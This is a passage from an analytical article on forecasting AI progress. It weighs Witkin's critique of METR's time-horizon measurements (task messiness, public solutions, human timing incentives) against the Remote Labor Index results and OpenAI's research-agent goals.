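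It would have been a fairer headline for anyone asking what AI could do in an office in early 2025. But a forecast also depends on the trend, and Kwa and colleagues found that success rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks. This is their best answer to Witkin, but it is limited because a computer could score even the messier tasks. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR concedes more about long tasks than Witkin asks it to. All the tasks in its suite are self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects need collaboration. The suite's task distribution is also defined so loosely that reasonable extrapolations could give quite different trends.

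Witkin also worries that models have seen the answers. He identified 35 of the 46 families of HCAST tasks in the suite. Eleven of those consist of tasks with public solutions, and in another ten the tasks are public. Newer models are more likely to have trained on this material, which could make the curve steeper as well as higher. When METR left out the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by the equivalent of about three months' growth, which gives some idea of how large the effect could be.

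Witkin is harshest about the human completion times, and calls the sampling behind them "unscientific in the extreme". METR recruited the professionals it timed mainly through its staff's own contacts, and the 97 HCAST tasks have only about three successful attempts each. METR also paid these people $50 to $100 an hour, so slow workers earned more.

The bonuses that Witkin also describes weaken the pay scheme's incentive to work slowly. Whoever finished a task fastest received a bonus equal to the hourly rate times the average time people spent on it. On a four-hour task at $75 an hour, taking an extra hour earns $75, while finishing first earns a $300 bonus. Working slowly therefore pays only if it reduces the chance of finishing first by less than 25 percentage points. Someone who expected to lose anyway would still gain from it, so some inflation of the times is likely.

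The small, unrepresentative sample is a weakness, but it mostly affects the level of the curve. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, errors in the human times changed the horizons much more than they changed the doubling time. Witkin's criticism therefore weakens claims like "this model can do 12 hours of work" much more than it weakens the estimated growth rate, unless METR's timing errors differed between long and short tasks.

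### Rankings and checkable work

Benchmarks can put models in a useful order. On the Remote Labor Index, where people judge whether a client would accept the work, Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1% of projects, Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and the older Opus 4.6 completed 4.2%. The AI judge was too generous but still ranked the models correctly. Newer models aren't always better at this work, though. The Decoder notes that Gemini 3 Pro came near the bottom of the freelance ranking, behind much older systems.

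They can also point to growth outside the domains the benchmarks cover. The best result on the freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in under eight months, and OpenAI's agents doubled their success on two-to-four-hour research tasks in seven months. Anyone who claims that benchmark gains don't carry over at all has to explain both results. But neither result provides a way to convert benchmark gains into real-world gains, since nobody has shown how many doublings of a time horizon correspond to a given gain in accepted freelance work.

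How much a forecast must adjust benchmark results depends on the target. Software repairs that must pass automatic tests are close to what METR measures, so its curve applies with a modest correction for messier code and vaguer instructions. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is much less similar to the measured tasks. Planning was still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produced in August, so there is little data from which to extrapolate their ability to decide what to study. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.
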